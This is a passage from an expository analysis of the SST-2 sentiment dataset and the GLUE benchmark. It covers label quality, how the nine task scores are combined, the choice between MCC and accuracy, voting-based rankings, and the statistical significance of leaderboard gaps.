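The only reason Wang and colleagues give for using plain accuracy on SST-2 is that the classes are balanced, and they state this as a default for GLUE's tasks, not for SST-2 in particular.

Convention probably also influenced the choice of accuracy. Socher and colleagues reported accuracy and compared their results with earlier accuracies on single review sentences, which had not exceeded 80% for several years. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) tested a type of neural network on nine datasets, including SST-2. It used accuracy by default but switched to the area under the ROC curve for a collection of ironic comments "because it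 is imbalanced". So researchers were already choosing measures by class balance three years before GLUE. But Wang and colleagues cite common practice only for MRPC and STS-B, so convention's influence on SST-2 is an inference.

Another likely reason is that neither class in SST-2 is of special interest. Mistaking praise for criticism is no worse than the reverse when no decision depends on the answer, and accuracy counts both errors equally. F1 would require choosing one class as positive in the statistical sense, and the name "positive" is no reason to choose praise. Wang and colleagues do not make this argument either.

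Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which suits the benchmark better than many practical uses of sentiment analysis. A hotel that uses a classifier to find complaints loses more by missing one than by reading a friendly comment unnecessarily, and probably far fewer than half of its comments are complaints. It would need to know the classifier's accuracy on each class separately, which an SST-2 score doesn't provide.

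### Are the 67,000 training items sentences?

Wang and colleagues write that they "use only sentence-level labels" for SST-2, but they list 67,000 training examples. These statements cannot both be true of the training set, because the whole treebank has only 11,855 sentences, and 6,920 of its training sentences are labeled positive or negative.

The first SST-2 training item in Hugging Face's copy is "hide new secretions from the parental units", a fragment, although the dataset card describes each item as a complete sentence. Other rows in a copy on Hugging Face include "low budget", "see this" and "taboo subject matter". Judging by the file sizes on the card, training items are also shorter than test items, averaging about 70 bytes compared with 119.

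The statement is true of the development and test sets, which contain only full sentences. Perhaps Wang and colleagues meant that they score systems only on sentences. That was an established practice. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), for example, trained on phrases and sentences and tested on sentences alone. If so, the wording is misleading. Hugging Face repeats it in its description of GLUE.

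GLUE's training set is also smaller than the full set of non-neutral phrases. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) count 76,961 such phrases in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, and Potts's figures add up to 77,616. GLUE has about 10,000 fewer, and Wang and colleagues do not say why.

Training on phrases helps. In the table below, the first three systems are recursive networks, which build a representation of each phrase from those of its parts. Socher and colleagues introduced the RNTN version. The convolutional network looks at short runs of neighbouring words, and Krishna and colleagues averaged its scores over 100 training runs. The BERT result, from *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019), is for the harder, five-class version of the task.

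| System | Classes | Accuracy, trained on sentences | Accuracy, trained on phrases too | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RNN | 2 | 78.2 | 82.4 | 4.2 |
| MV-RNN | 2 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 2.9 |
| RNTN | 2 | 79.8 | 85.4 | 5.6 |
| Convolutional network | 2 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 5 | 53.0 | 55.1 | 2.1 |

The RNTN gains most, which makes sense because it can learn from a label at every level of the sentence. With sentence labels alone, it does slightly worse than the MV-RNN, so much of its advantage in the 2013 paper depended on the new data.

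Two SST-2 scores are comparable only if both systems had the same training labels, because even a two-point gain could change the order of systems on a leaderboard. Several datasets share the SST-2 name. The training data in Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank*, a different two-class copy, is at sentence level, according to its card. According to another Hugging Face card, results on its version should not be compared with GLUE's SST-2 scores.

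The phrases also make it risky to set aside part of the training data for validation. A random tenth of the 67,349 items would contain many phrases whose parent sentences were in the rest, so a system could do well on it partly through memorization. For example, the training data contains both "run for cover" and a sentence ending in "would make lesser men run for cover". It is safer to keep all the phrases from a sentence on the same side of the split, or to use GLUE's development set.

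Of those two items, the phrase is labeled negative and the sentence, which seems to admire a film-maker's persistence, is labeled positive. Neither label is wrong, since the workers rated each item by itself. Other phrase labels are harder to defend. In the copy on Hugging Face, "complex story" is positive and "volletta wallace 's maternal fury" is negative, though a critic could use either phrase in praise or in complaint. Such labels affect only what a system learns, because the test set has no standalone phrases.

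### The missing neutral sentences

GLUE drops the treebank's neutral sentences, which make up 389 of its 2,210 test sentences, or 17.6%. A two-class system would have to label each of these positive or negative, and would be wrong every time. A system that is right on 95% of the SST-2 test set would therefore get about 1,730 sentences right, or 78% of the full 2,210.

Adding a third label, neutral, does not solve the problem. Potts and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on five collections of reviews, including the treebank. On the treebank's test sentences, its F1 was 89.0 for positive, 84.1 for negative and 43.5 for neutral.

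Part of the problem is the neutral class itself. Most of the neutral training examples were three-star reviews of businesses and products, which may contain as much praise as complaint. In the treebank, a middling average rating can mean that a sentence expresses no opinion, that it expresses two, or that readers could not tell what the critic thought. Potts and colleagues independently checked the treebank's development labels and argue that its neutral class mixes these cases. The score of 43.5 therefore understates how well a system could recognise sentences that express no opinion. Still, a program that reads real reviews will encounter all of these cases, and SST-2 accuracy doesn't measure how well it handles them.

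The two-class labels also merge strong opinions with mild ones. In *Supervised sentiment analysis*, Potts reports that only 2,380 of the 6,920 positive and negative training sentences, about a third, belong to the two extreme classes. Accuracy counts a mistake on "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" the same as one on "Light, cute and forgettable". Workers gave the first an average rating of 0.93 and the second 0.6, at the edge of the neutral band.

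### Labels that readers dispute

An average of three ratings is not very precise. Socher and colleagues report an average variance of 9.72 on the 25-point scale. This seems to be the variance among the ratings of a single phrase, which would put a typical rating about three points from the phrase's average. The neutral band is only about five points wide, so a different set of workers would have moved many mild sentences into or out of SST-2.

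Krishna and colleagues tested this on the 447 test sentences that contain a negation or have the form "A but B". Nine new workers rated each sentence as 0 for negative, 0.5 for neutral or 1 for positive. The researchers averaged the ratings for each sentence and applied several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.66, for instance, a sentence counts as positive if its average is above 0.66, negative if below 0.34, and neutral otherwise. The last two columns give average accuracy on the sentences that were not neutral.

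| Threshold | Neutral | Opposite of SST-2 label | Convolutional network | With ELMo |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 10 | 15 | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| 0.66 | 70 | 4 | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.75 | 95 | 2 | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.90 | 234 | 0 | 87.6% | 93.1% |

Few labels were plainly wrong, but far more sentences were ambiguous. The workers' average fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the label for 15 sentences, and most of these were close calls, since only four remained at the next threshold. More than half of the sentences failed the highest threshold, which required at least eight of the nine workers to agree and allowed the ninth to differ only by answering "neutral". One doubtful case was "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which averaged 0.56.

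The systems made many of their mistakes on these doubtful sentences. Judging by the table, the ELMo system was wrong on about 18% of the 224 sentences that became neutral between the lowest and highest thresholds, but only 7% of the 213 clearest ones. Some of its errors were therefore answers a reasonable reader might also have given.

This matters more as scores rise. A system with 95% accuracy makes 91 mistakes on the test set. If it always matched the nine workers' average, 15 of those mistakes could come from this quarter of the test set. The other three quarters are probably clearer, because Krishna and colleagues chose constructions that often combine good and bad points.

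### Errors on negation and contrast

The same 447 sentences show how an overall accuracy can hide a weakness. They make up 24.5% of the test set, and systems that do well on the rest can do noticeably worse on them. Krishna and colleagues give the accuracies on all sentences and on this group, from which the figures for the remaining 1,374 sentences follow:

| | All test sentences | "But" or negation | All others |
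|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional network | 86.0% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
| With ELMo | 88.9% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Gain | 2.9 | 7.1 | 1.5 |

ELMo removed most of a specific weakness on sentences containing a contrast or a negation, and helped much less elsewhere. About 32 of the 53 extra sentences it got right were of this kind. The overall scores alone show only a modest improvement, without showing where it occurred.

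Socher and colleagues found a larger contrast in how two systems with similar accuracy handled negation. Their RNTN scored 85.4% at labelling sentences as positive or negative, and a simple statistical classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words scored 83.1%. They then negated 21 positive sentences, for example by changing "most compelling" to "least compelling". The RNTN correctly switched from positive to negative on 15 of the 21 (71.4%), and the word-pair classifier did so on four (19.0%).

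They also tested the systems on 131 sentences with "but". To pass, a system had to correctly classify the phrase on each side of "but" and the larger phrase that "but" introduces. The RNTN passed on 41% and the word-pair classifier on 27%. The team designed these tests to show what their own model could do, and the negation set is very small. But the difference of 15 to four on that set is hard to attribute to chance, and it doesn't show up in the two-point lead in accuracy.

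GLUE's phrase-level training data may help with sentences that contain a negation or a contrast, even though most of the phrases are too short to have either. Krishna and colleagues found one in only 5.0% of the phrases, compared with 24.6% of the training sentences. But there are so many more phrases that they still provide about 3,800 examples instead of 1,700, though many are parts of the same sentences. *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* tested BERT on a separate set of difficult sentences, grouped by the source of the difficulty. The version trained on phrases did much better on negation than the one trained on sentences alone, but worse on irony.

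## How nine results become one GLUE score

A system's GLUE score is the mean of its nine task scores, so its Matthews correlation (MCC) on CoLA and its accuracy on SST-2 each contribute one ninth. But CoLA has had much more influence on the rankings, because its scores are in different units and vary more between systems.

### The calculation

Some tasks have two measures, such as accuracy and F1 for MRPC. Wang and colleagues average the two to get a single score for the task. They multiply all scores by 100 and take the unweighted mean of the nine, which is known as a macro-average. The results of CBoW, the word-averaging system, show how this works:

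| Task | Published result | Task score |
|---|---:|---:|
| CoLA | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| SST-2 | 80.0 | 80.00 |
| MRPC | 73.4 and 81.5 | 77.45 |
| QQP | 79.1 and 51.4 | 65.25 |
| STS-B | 61.2 and 58.7 | 59.95 |
| MNLI | 56.0 and 56.4 | 56.20 |
| QNLI | 72.1 | 72.10 |
| RTE | 54.1 | 54.10 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.10 |
| Sum | | 530.15 |

The GLUE score is 530.15 / 9 = 58.9, which matches the published figure. The same calculation gives the published average for 14 of the 17 systems in the GLUE team's results, and comes within about 0.1 for the other three.

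Researchers who leave out WNLI divide by eight, so their averages are not comparable with the official ones. Without WNLI, CBoW's average would fall from 58.9 to 58.1, while the average of the best of the 17 systems would rise from 70.0 to 70.6.

GLUE gives each task an equal share of the score, which keeps the largest dataset from dominating it. About 391,000 of GLUE's roughly 425,000 test examples belong to QQP. If the score were instead the percentage of correct answers across all test examples, QQP would make up 92% of it and CoLA a quarter of one percent.

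### The same lack of skill earns 0, 50 or 65 points

A program that always gives the most common label scores 0 on CoLA, about 50 on SST-2 and 65.1 on WNLI. The difference between CoLA and WNLI comes almost entirely from the measure, because the two tasks are about equally unbalanced. GLUE scores its four unbalanced classification tasks in three different ways:

| Task | Share of the larger class | Measure | Score for always giving the majority label |
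|---|---:|---|---:|
| CoLA | 70% | MCC | 0 |
| MRPC | 68% | mean of accuracy and F1 | about 74 |
| WNLI | 65% | accuracy | 65.1 |
| QQP | 63% | mean of accuracy and F1 | about 32 |
| SST-2 | 50% | accuracy | about 50 |

The figures for MRPC and QQP assume that each test set has the class shares that Wang and colleagues give for its dataset. The QQP figures are only rough, because they report that its test labels have a different distribution from its training labels.

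Averaging accuracy with F1 also means that, on QQP, always guessing the rarer label scores higher than always guessing the more common one. If 37% of the pairs are duplicates, always answering "duplicate" earns an accuracy of 37 and an F1 of 54, for a task score of about 46. Always answering "not duplicate" earns an accuracy of 63 but an F1 of 0, for a task score of about 32, which is 14 points lower.

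Scoring CoLA by accuracy instead of MCC would have raised CBoW's average by nearly 8 points (about 70 / 9), from 58.9 to 66.7, with the same answers.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, object to averaging because a task whose scores are on a larger scale than the others dominates the ranking. Their worst case, a measure with no upper limit, does not arise in GLUE, where a perfect system would score 100 on every task. But GLUE's scales still differ below 100, and the difference between accuracy and MCC is easy to calculate.

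Suppose a system accepts as many CoLA sentences as the linguists did. It must then make equal numbers of mistakes in each direction. Let e be the share of all sentences that are good but rejected, which is also the share that are bad but accepted, and let π be the share of acceptable sentences. Then

accuracy = 1 − 2e

covariance = (π − e) − π² = π(1 − π) − e

MCC = 1 − e / [π(1 − π)] = 1 − (1 − accuracy) / [2π(1 − π)]

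When 70% of the sentences are acceptable (π = 0.7), 2π(1 − π) is 0.42, so one point of accuracy corresponds to 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4 points of MCC. A one-point gain in accuracy on CoLA therefore raises the GLUE score by 0.26, while the same gain on SST-2 raises it by 0.11.

Scoring CoLA by accuracy instead of MCC would have narrowed the gaps between systems. The GLUE team's best CoLA score was an MCC of 35.0, which by the formula corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. CBoW was 35 points behind on MCC, but its accuracy of about 70% would have put it only about 3 points behind. That deficit would have lowered its GLUE average by 0.3 points instead of 3.9.

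### The value of one more correct answer

The size of the test set matters as well as the measure, because each answer counts for more in a small set.

| Task | Test examples | Added to the task score | Added to the GLUE score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WNLI | 146 | 0.68 | 0.076 |
| CoLA | 1,063 | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.055 | 0.006 |

One more correct answer on WNLI raises the GLUE score about as much as three on CoLA, twelve on SST-2 or more than 130 on MNLI. The CoLA figure is an average for a system that accepts 70% of the sentences. If such a system has an MCC of 0.60, correctly rejecting one more bad sentence adds 0.029 to its GLUE score, and correctly accepting one more good sentence adds 0.021.

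Scores at the top of the leaderboard are close enough for these amounts to matter. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a later set of results in which the third and fourth systems average 90.88 and 90.86, a gap smaller than the effect of one CoLA answer on the average.

### Which tasks separate the systems

A task can change the ranking only if systems score differently on it. The table gives the lowest and highest scores on each task among the GLUE team's 17 systems. The last column is the difference divided by nine, the most that the task could move one system's average relative to another's.

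| Task | Lowest | Highest | Effect on the GLUE score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLA | 0.0 | 35.0 | 3.9 |
| STS-B | 54.0 | 79.3 | 2.8 |
| MNLI | 56.2 | 76.8 | 2.3 |
| QQP | 65.3 | 76.3 | 1.2 |
| SST-2 | 80.0 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| RTE | 50.1 | 59.2 | 1.0 |
| QNLI | 70.8 | 79.8 | 1.0 |
| MRPC | 74.2 | 81.4 | 0.8 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0.0 |

CoLA had more than three times as much influence on the GLUE score as SST-2. Part of this difference comes from the units. If SST-2 were scored with MCC, its range would roughly double and its effect would rise to about 2.3 points. WNLI had no influence, even though each answer carries a lot of weight, because every system's WNLI score comes from the same constant answer.

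GenSen, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, scored only 7.7 on CoLA and came fifth overall, with an average of 66.2. Without CoLA, it would have come second, and the third-place system would have dropped to seventh. That system was a network that used ELMo word vectors and was trained separately on each task. Removing SST-2 instead would have lifted GenSen only to third and left the top two unchanged.

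The ranges narrowed as systems improved, but CoLA scores still varied more than SST-2 scores. Among five of the six leading models in May 2021, CoLA scores ran from 71.5 to 74.8, a difference that could move the average by 0.37 points. SST-2 scores ran from 97.0 to 97.5, which could move it by 0.06 points. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that averaging gives extra weight to tasks with more room for improvement. A perfect SST-2 score would have added at most 0.3 points to any of those five averages, while a perfect CoLA score would have added about 3.

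### Geometric and harmonic means

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, proposed replacing the ordinary mean with the geometric or harmonic mean. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. One low score reduces both more than it reduces the ordinary mean, so high scores on other tasks compensate less for a serious weakness.

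Recalculating the scores with the geometric mean moved the human baseline (people's scores on the tasks) from 16th place on the GLUE leaderboard to first. Humans scored 86.91, and DeBERTa, the Microsoft model that had been leading, scored 86.25. The paper concluded that people were still ahead.

Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean does not seem to have caused this reversal. DeBERTa's arithmetic mean of 90.8 implies that its scores on RTE and WNLI, which the published table leaves out, averaged about 94. The geometric mean of all its task results is then about 90.5, not the reported 86.25. Getting 86.25 requires an extra score of about 53, presumably from GLUE's diagnostic set, which does not count towards the official average. The human figure can be reproduced without one.

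So the comparison appears to include DeBERTa's low diagnostic score but no diagnostic score for humans. Without that score, DeBERTa leads by more than three points. Wang and colleagues had six researchers label part of the diagnostic set, and they averaged 80. Including that figure would lower the human geometric mean to about 86.3, level with DeBERTa's. Rofin and colleagues also tried the geometric mean on GLUE, and the top seven systems stayed in the same order.

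The proposal has a more basic problem with CoLA. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so CBoW and Skip-Thought would both have had a GLUE score of 0, however well they did on the other eight tasks. MCC can also be negative, and then the geometric mean may not exist. Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge that some averages cannot handle zero or negative scores, but offer no remedy.

### Ranking systems task by task

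A different approach ignores the size of the scores and uses only the order of the systems on each task. It treats the tasks as voters and the systems as candidates, which removes the problem of units, because a system that comes third on CoLA comes third whether the measure is MCC multiplied by 1 or by 100. (Switching from MCC to accuracy could still change the order.)

GenSen placed fifth, but it scored higher than each of the systems in second, third and fourth place on four tasks, lower on four, and the same on WNLI. Counting task wins would leave it tied with all three, so its fifth place depends on the size of the margins, especially on CoLA.

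State-of-the-art claims often rest on such margins. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed for these claims, recommends checking how often a leading system wins on individual tasks and how easily it loses its lead when the tasks change. It cautions that a fragile lead may reflect either a diverse benchmark or dependence on a few tasks. Both seem to apply to GLUE's first results, since CoLA tests something the other tasks largely do not, and it alone kept GenSen out of second place.

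Colombo and colleagues would ideally use the Kemeny consensus, which is the overall ranking that differs from the task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. Finding it can take too long when there are many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count. In the usual version, a system's score is the number of other systems it beats on each task, added up across all tasks.

The Borda count and the mean ranked 105 systems on the GLUE leaderboard in nearly the same order. Under the Borda count, the top three did not change, and eight of the top ten stayed in the top ten. One system rose from 11th to eighth. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.92, which means that about 96% of all pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

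Rofin and colleagues tried a wider range of voting rules on 30 GLUE systems, and some changed the ranking more. The human baseline was 15th by the mean but second under the plurality rule, which counts only first places. It also came second under the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. People had the best scores on several tasks, including RTE and MNLI, but were so far behind on others that their average was mediocre.

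These results do not show that the human baseline deserved second place, because the plurality rule disregards how badly a system does on the tasks it doesn't win. That suits a search for specialists better than a test of general ability. The rule also left 25 systems tied, so it is of little use for ranking a whole leaderboard.

Their study reports a Kendall's tau of only 0.41 between the Borda ranking and the mean's, which seems to contradict Colombo and colleagues. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the study's other results, in which the two rankings have the same top seven and the same bottom seven. A tau of 0.41 would require about four fifths of the remaining pairs to be reversed. The 0.92 from the larger set is more believable.

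### The choice of tasks

Because each task has equal weight, a skill that several tasks test has more weight in the average. The four inference tasks make up 44% of the GLUE score, the three similarity and paraphrase tasks 33%, and the two single-sentence tasks 22%.

Dehghani and colleagues mention one remedy: averaging the scores within each group of tasks, then averaging the group scores. If GLUE did this with its three groups, CoLA's weight would rise from a ninth to a sixth, and GenSen would drop from fifth place to sixth place. If CoLA were left out entirely, GenSen would be second.

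More broadly, Dehghani and colleagues object that most GLUE tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate to each other. They count seven such tasks out of eight, but the correct count is seven out of nine. In their view, the emphasis on text pairs favours models that can compare the words of both texts directly, such as those built on the Transformer, the design behind BERT. A different but equally reasonable choice of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other kinds of model.

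"The Benchmark Lottery" measures how much task choice matters, using the scores of more than 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor. There are 70 ways to choose four tasks from eight. Ranking the models by their average score on each set of four produced six different winners and nearly 60 different top threes.

This is strong evidence that small leads depend on which tasks are included, but it exaggerates the problem for the full benchmark, since an average over four tasks is less stable than one over eight. Many of the models were also variants of the same design, and models with similar scores easily change rank.

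Colombo and colleagues found that removing tasks at random changed Borda rankings on GLUE less than it changed rankings by the mean. But no aggregation method can avoid the problem completely. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Zhang and Hardt as a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tasks rank systems the same way, removing one changes the overall ranking little, but the extra tasks add little information.

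### The case for the simple mean

*SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's successor, defends equal weights by citing the lack of "a fair criterion" for weighting the tasks, in a passage that Shavrina and Malykh quote. This defence is reasonable, because any other set of weights would need an argument that, say, entailment matters twice as much as acceptability. But it does not justify mixing MCC with accuracy, because the choice of units also affects how much each task counts, even if nobody intended it to.

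The mean has a more technical advantage over the voting rules. Under the mean, the order of two systems depends only on their own scores. Under the Borda count, a newcomer can reverse it. Suppose system A beats system B on two of three tasks. With no other systems present, A has two points and B has one. Two new systems then join, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third:

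| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

With the Borda count, adding a new system can reverse the order of A and B even though neither has changed. Rofin and colleagues built up the GLUE leaderboard one system at a time, in random order, and counted how often a new system changed the existing ranking. This happened about eight times per run with the Borda count and never with the mean. It is a considerable drawback for a public leaderboard, where new systems arrive constantly.

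The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more candidates, no rule that uses only rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant candidates and avoid letting one voter decide everything. This result does not apply to the mean, because the mean uses the size of the scores. But the mean requires a point on one task to be worth the same as a point on another, which is not true of GLUE's mixture of measures.

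Using the size of the scores is often an advantage. A majority vote counts a lead of 0.1 points on SST-2 and a lead of 24 points on CoLA as one win each, though the CoLA lead is far more informative about the systems.

Critics of the mean also disagree about what is wrong with it. Rofin and colleagues question whether success on one task should make up for failure on another. Dehghani and colleagues object that one poor result can ruin a model's overall ranking, even if a user needs only what the model does best. This objection matters less for GLUE, because its creators wanted to reward systems that do well across many tasks. Rofin and colleagues' concern has more force, since a system can reach a fairly high average with almost no ability to judge grammar, as GenSen did.

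A more recent objection is that the mean is comparatively easy to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to add to a model's training data to rank it first. They did not test GLUE. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, the typical model would need 13 of the 24 tasks under the mean and 22 under mean win rate. Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks, and it gives the same ranking as the Borda count when there are no ties.

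The mean is easier to manipulate because a very large gain on a few tasks can outweigh small deficits on all the others. On GLUE, the obvious target would be CoLA. In the results that Rofin and colleagues used, the average scores of the first and seventh systems were 0.70 points apart, so the seventh could have matched the first by gaining 6.3 points on CoLA alone. SST-2 scores were around 97, so a perfect score there would have closed less than half the gap.

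## How much of a score difference is chance

Chance affects a GLUE score in two ways. The test set is only a sample of sentences, and a system would score somewhat higher or lower on another sample. Fine-tuning also involves random choices, so training the same model twice on the same data produces different scores. On CoLA, either effect can shift a score by several points. On SST-2, the shifts are usually below one point, but the gaps between leading systems are usually that small too.

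### The luck of the test sentences

If a system would classify a share p of all possible sentences correctly, its accuracy on a random sample of n sentences has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)/n], called the standard error. For a system with 95% accuracy on SST-2's 1,821 test sentences, this is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,821), or 0.5 percentage points. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many random test sets and computed this range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain p.

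| Task | Test examples | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 1,821 | accuracy 95 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |
| WNLI | 146 | accuracy 65 | 3.9 | ±7.7 |
| CoLA | 1,063 | accuracy 85 | 1.1 | ±2.1 |
| CoLA, same answers | 1,063 | MCC 64 | 2.6 | ±5.0 |

The last row needs a different formula because MCC is not an average over sentences. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) derives one by calculating how much MCC changes when the share of sentences in each cell of the confusion matrix changes slightly, then combining these rates of change with the random variation in the shares.

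Take a system with 85% accuracy that accepts 70% of the CoLA sentences, as the linguists did. Its true positives are 0.625 of all sentences, its true negatives 0.225, and its false positives and false negatives 0.075 each, so its MCC is 0.643. The denominator of the MCC formula is 0.21. The slope for false positives is

−FN / 0.21 − (MCC / 2) × (1/0.70 + 1/0.30) = −0.357 − 1.531 = −1.89

where 0.70 is the share of sentences the system accepts and 0.30 the share that are truly unacceptable. The slope for false negatives is the same. The corresponding slopes for true positives and true negatives are 0.15 and 0.83. The variance of MCC is the average squared slope, weighted by the shares, divided by the number of sentences:

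(0.625 × 0.15² + 0.225 × 0.83² + 0.15 × 1.89²) / 1,063 = 0.705 / 1,063

(The full formula also subtracts the square of the average slope, which is zero for MCC.) The standard error is the square root, 0.026, so the interval is ±0.050, or five points on GLUE's scale. This agrees with the earlier conversion of one point of accuracy on CoLA to about 2.4 points of MCC.

MCC is a Pearson correlation, but the textbook interval for correlations is too narrow for it, because that interval assumes that both variables follow a bell curve. The interval depends only on the score and the number of examples, and here it gives ±3.5 points. In simulations with 1,000 examples, evenly divided classes and a true MCC of 0.6, Itaya and colleagues found that the textbook intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. That fell to 78% when one class made up 10% of the examples. Their own intervals contained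 the true value close to 95% of the time in both cases.

Even ±5 points may be too narrow a margin for CoLA. The formula treats the sentences as independent draws, but they come from 23 publications, and examples from the same publication tend to resemble each other.

By the same arithmetic, a leading system's GLUE average has an interval of roughly ±0.7 points, almost all of it from CoLA and WNLI. Lovell and colleagues argue that researchers should reduce this kind of uncertainty before debating which metric is best. Their argument is reasonable for CoLA, because the interval there is wider than the three points that the system with lopsided answers gained under MCC.

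### Comparing two systems on the same sentences

These intervals are a poor guide to whether one system is better than another. Both systems are tested on the same sentences, so an unusually hard test set lowers both scores, and much of the chance variation cancels out in the difference between them. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the sentences that one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

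Suppose systems A and B score 95.0% and 95.9% on SST-2:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| A right | 1,718 | 12 |
| A wrong | 28 | 63 |

If the systems were equally good, each of the 40 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split of 28 to 12, or a more uneven one, has a probability of only 1.7%. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for accuracy, often uses an approximation:

(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 6.4

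Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, so B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The separate intervals for A and B overlap, so a reader who compared only those would have missed the difference.

Suppose the scores stay the same but the systems disagree on 100 sentences, with B right on 58 and A on 42. The statistic falls to 2.56, and a split at least this uneven would happen 13% of the time by chance. Judging whether a lead is significant therefore requires more than the two accuracies.

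Anyone with both systems' SST-2 predictions and published accuracies can run this test without GLUE's hidden labels. When two systems disagree on a task with two labels, exactly one of them is right. If the predictions differ on 40 sentences and the accuracies show that B got 16 more right than A, then B was right on 28 of the 40 and A on 12. Rounding in the published scores can shift these counts by a sentence or two.

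McNemar's test does not apply to MCC, so *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends a randomisation test for CoLA. A program goes through the sentences, swapping the two systems' answers on each with probability one half, and then recomputes the difference in MCC. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference arises by chance. Unlike the McNemar shortcut, this test requires the labels, so outside researchers can run it only on the development set.

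Paired tests can overturn published conclusions. Itaya and colleagues re-examined a BERT-based program for finding stretches of DNA called enhancers. Its creators had reported an MCC of 0.514 on a test set of 400 sequences, against 0.46 to 0.496 for three older programs. The individual predictions were not available, so the team tried the possible overlaps between the programs' mistakes. The new program's lead was statistically significant in almost none of these cases.

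### How small an improvement GLUE can detect

A test can also miss a real improvement. Its power is the probability that it will detect a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In an example from Card and colleagues, a new model is two points better than an old one, and the two agree on 90% of items. With 500 test items, McNemar's test has a power of only about 25%. Experiments that reach significance exaggerate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average, because in a sample this small the observed difference has to be larger than the true one to be significant. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the exaggeration almost disappears.

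To apply this to GLUE, the team needed to know how often strong systems agree. They obtained the test predictions of ten, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and fitted a formula:

agreement = 0.41 + 0.58 × accuracy of the weaker system − 0.47 × difference in accuracy

They then calculated the smallest gain over the best score of May 2020 that a test would detect with 80% power. The last column is the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

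| Task | Best accuracy | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WNLI | 94.5 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| RTE | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| SST-2 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI, matched | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QNLI | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The best SST-2 system made about 51 mistakes, and a successor would have to make 19 fewer to have a good chance of a significant result. On WNLI, it would have to correct nearly all of the remaining eight mistakes. The average claimed gains also include large early gains such as BERT's. From the trend, Card and colleagues expected the next SST-2 record to improve on the last by only 0.18 points, and suggested enlarging or retiring SST-2 and MRPC.

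In one survey, most papers reported no significance test on the test set. By the survey's estimate, only 46% of 57 claimed improvements had adequate power, and about half would have been significant.

The threshold for SST-2 depends heavily on how much the two systems agree. A different method, which doesn't use past GLUE results, gives a range of 0.43 to 1.35 points. Two versions of the same model usually make many of the same mistakes, so a test can detect a smaller difference between them.

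CoLA is missing from the table because the analysis covers only accuracy. If the agreement formula also holds for CoLA, a system with an MCC of 74 would need a lead of roughly six points for 80% power. Most of the leading models in May 2021 were closer together than that, so the test set was probably too small to rank them reliably.

### Training the same model again

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks. They changed only the seeds, which are the numbers that start a random-number generator. One seed set the starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label and has only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. The other set the order of the training examples. They ran all 625 combinations of 25 seeds of each type on CoLA, and 225 combinations on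 the larger SST-2.

On the development sets, the scores had a standard deviation of 10.1 points of MCC on CoLA and 0.28 points of accuracy on SST-2. Little of this gap comes from the difference in metrics, since 0.28 points of accuracy on SST-2 is only about 0.56 points of MCC. The starting weights and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation in scores.

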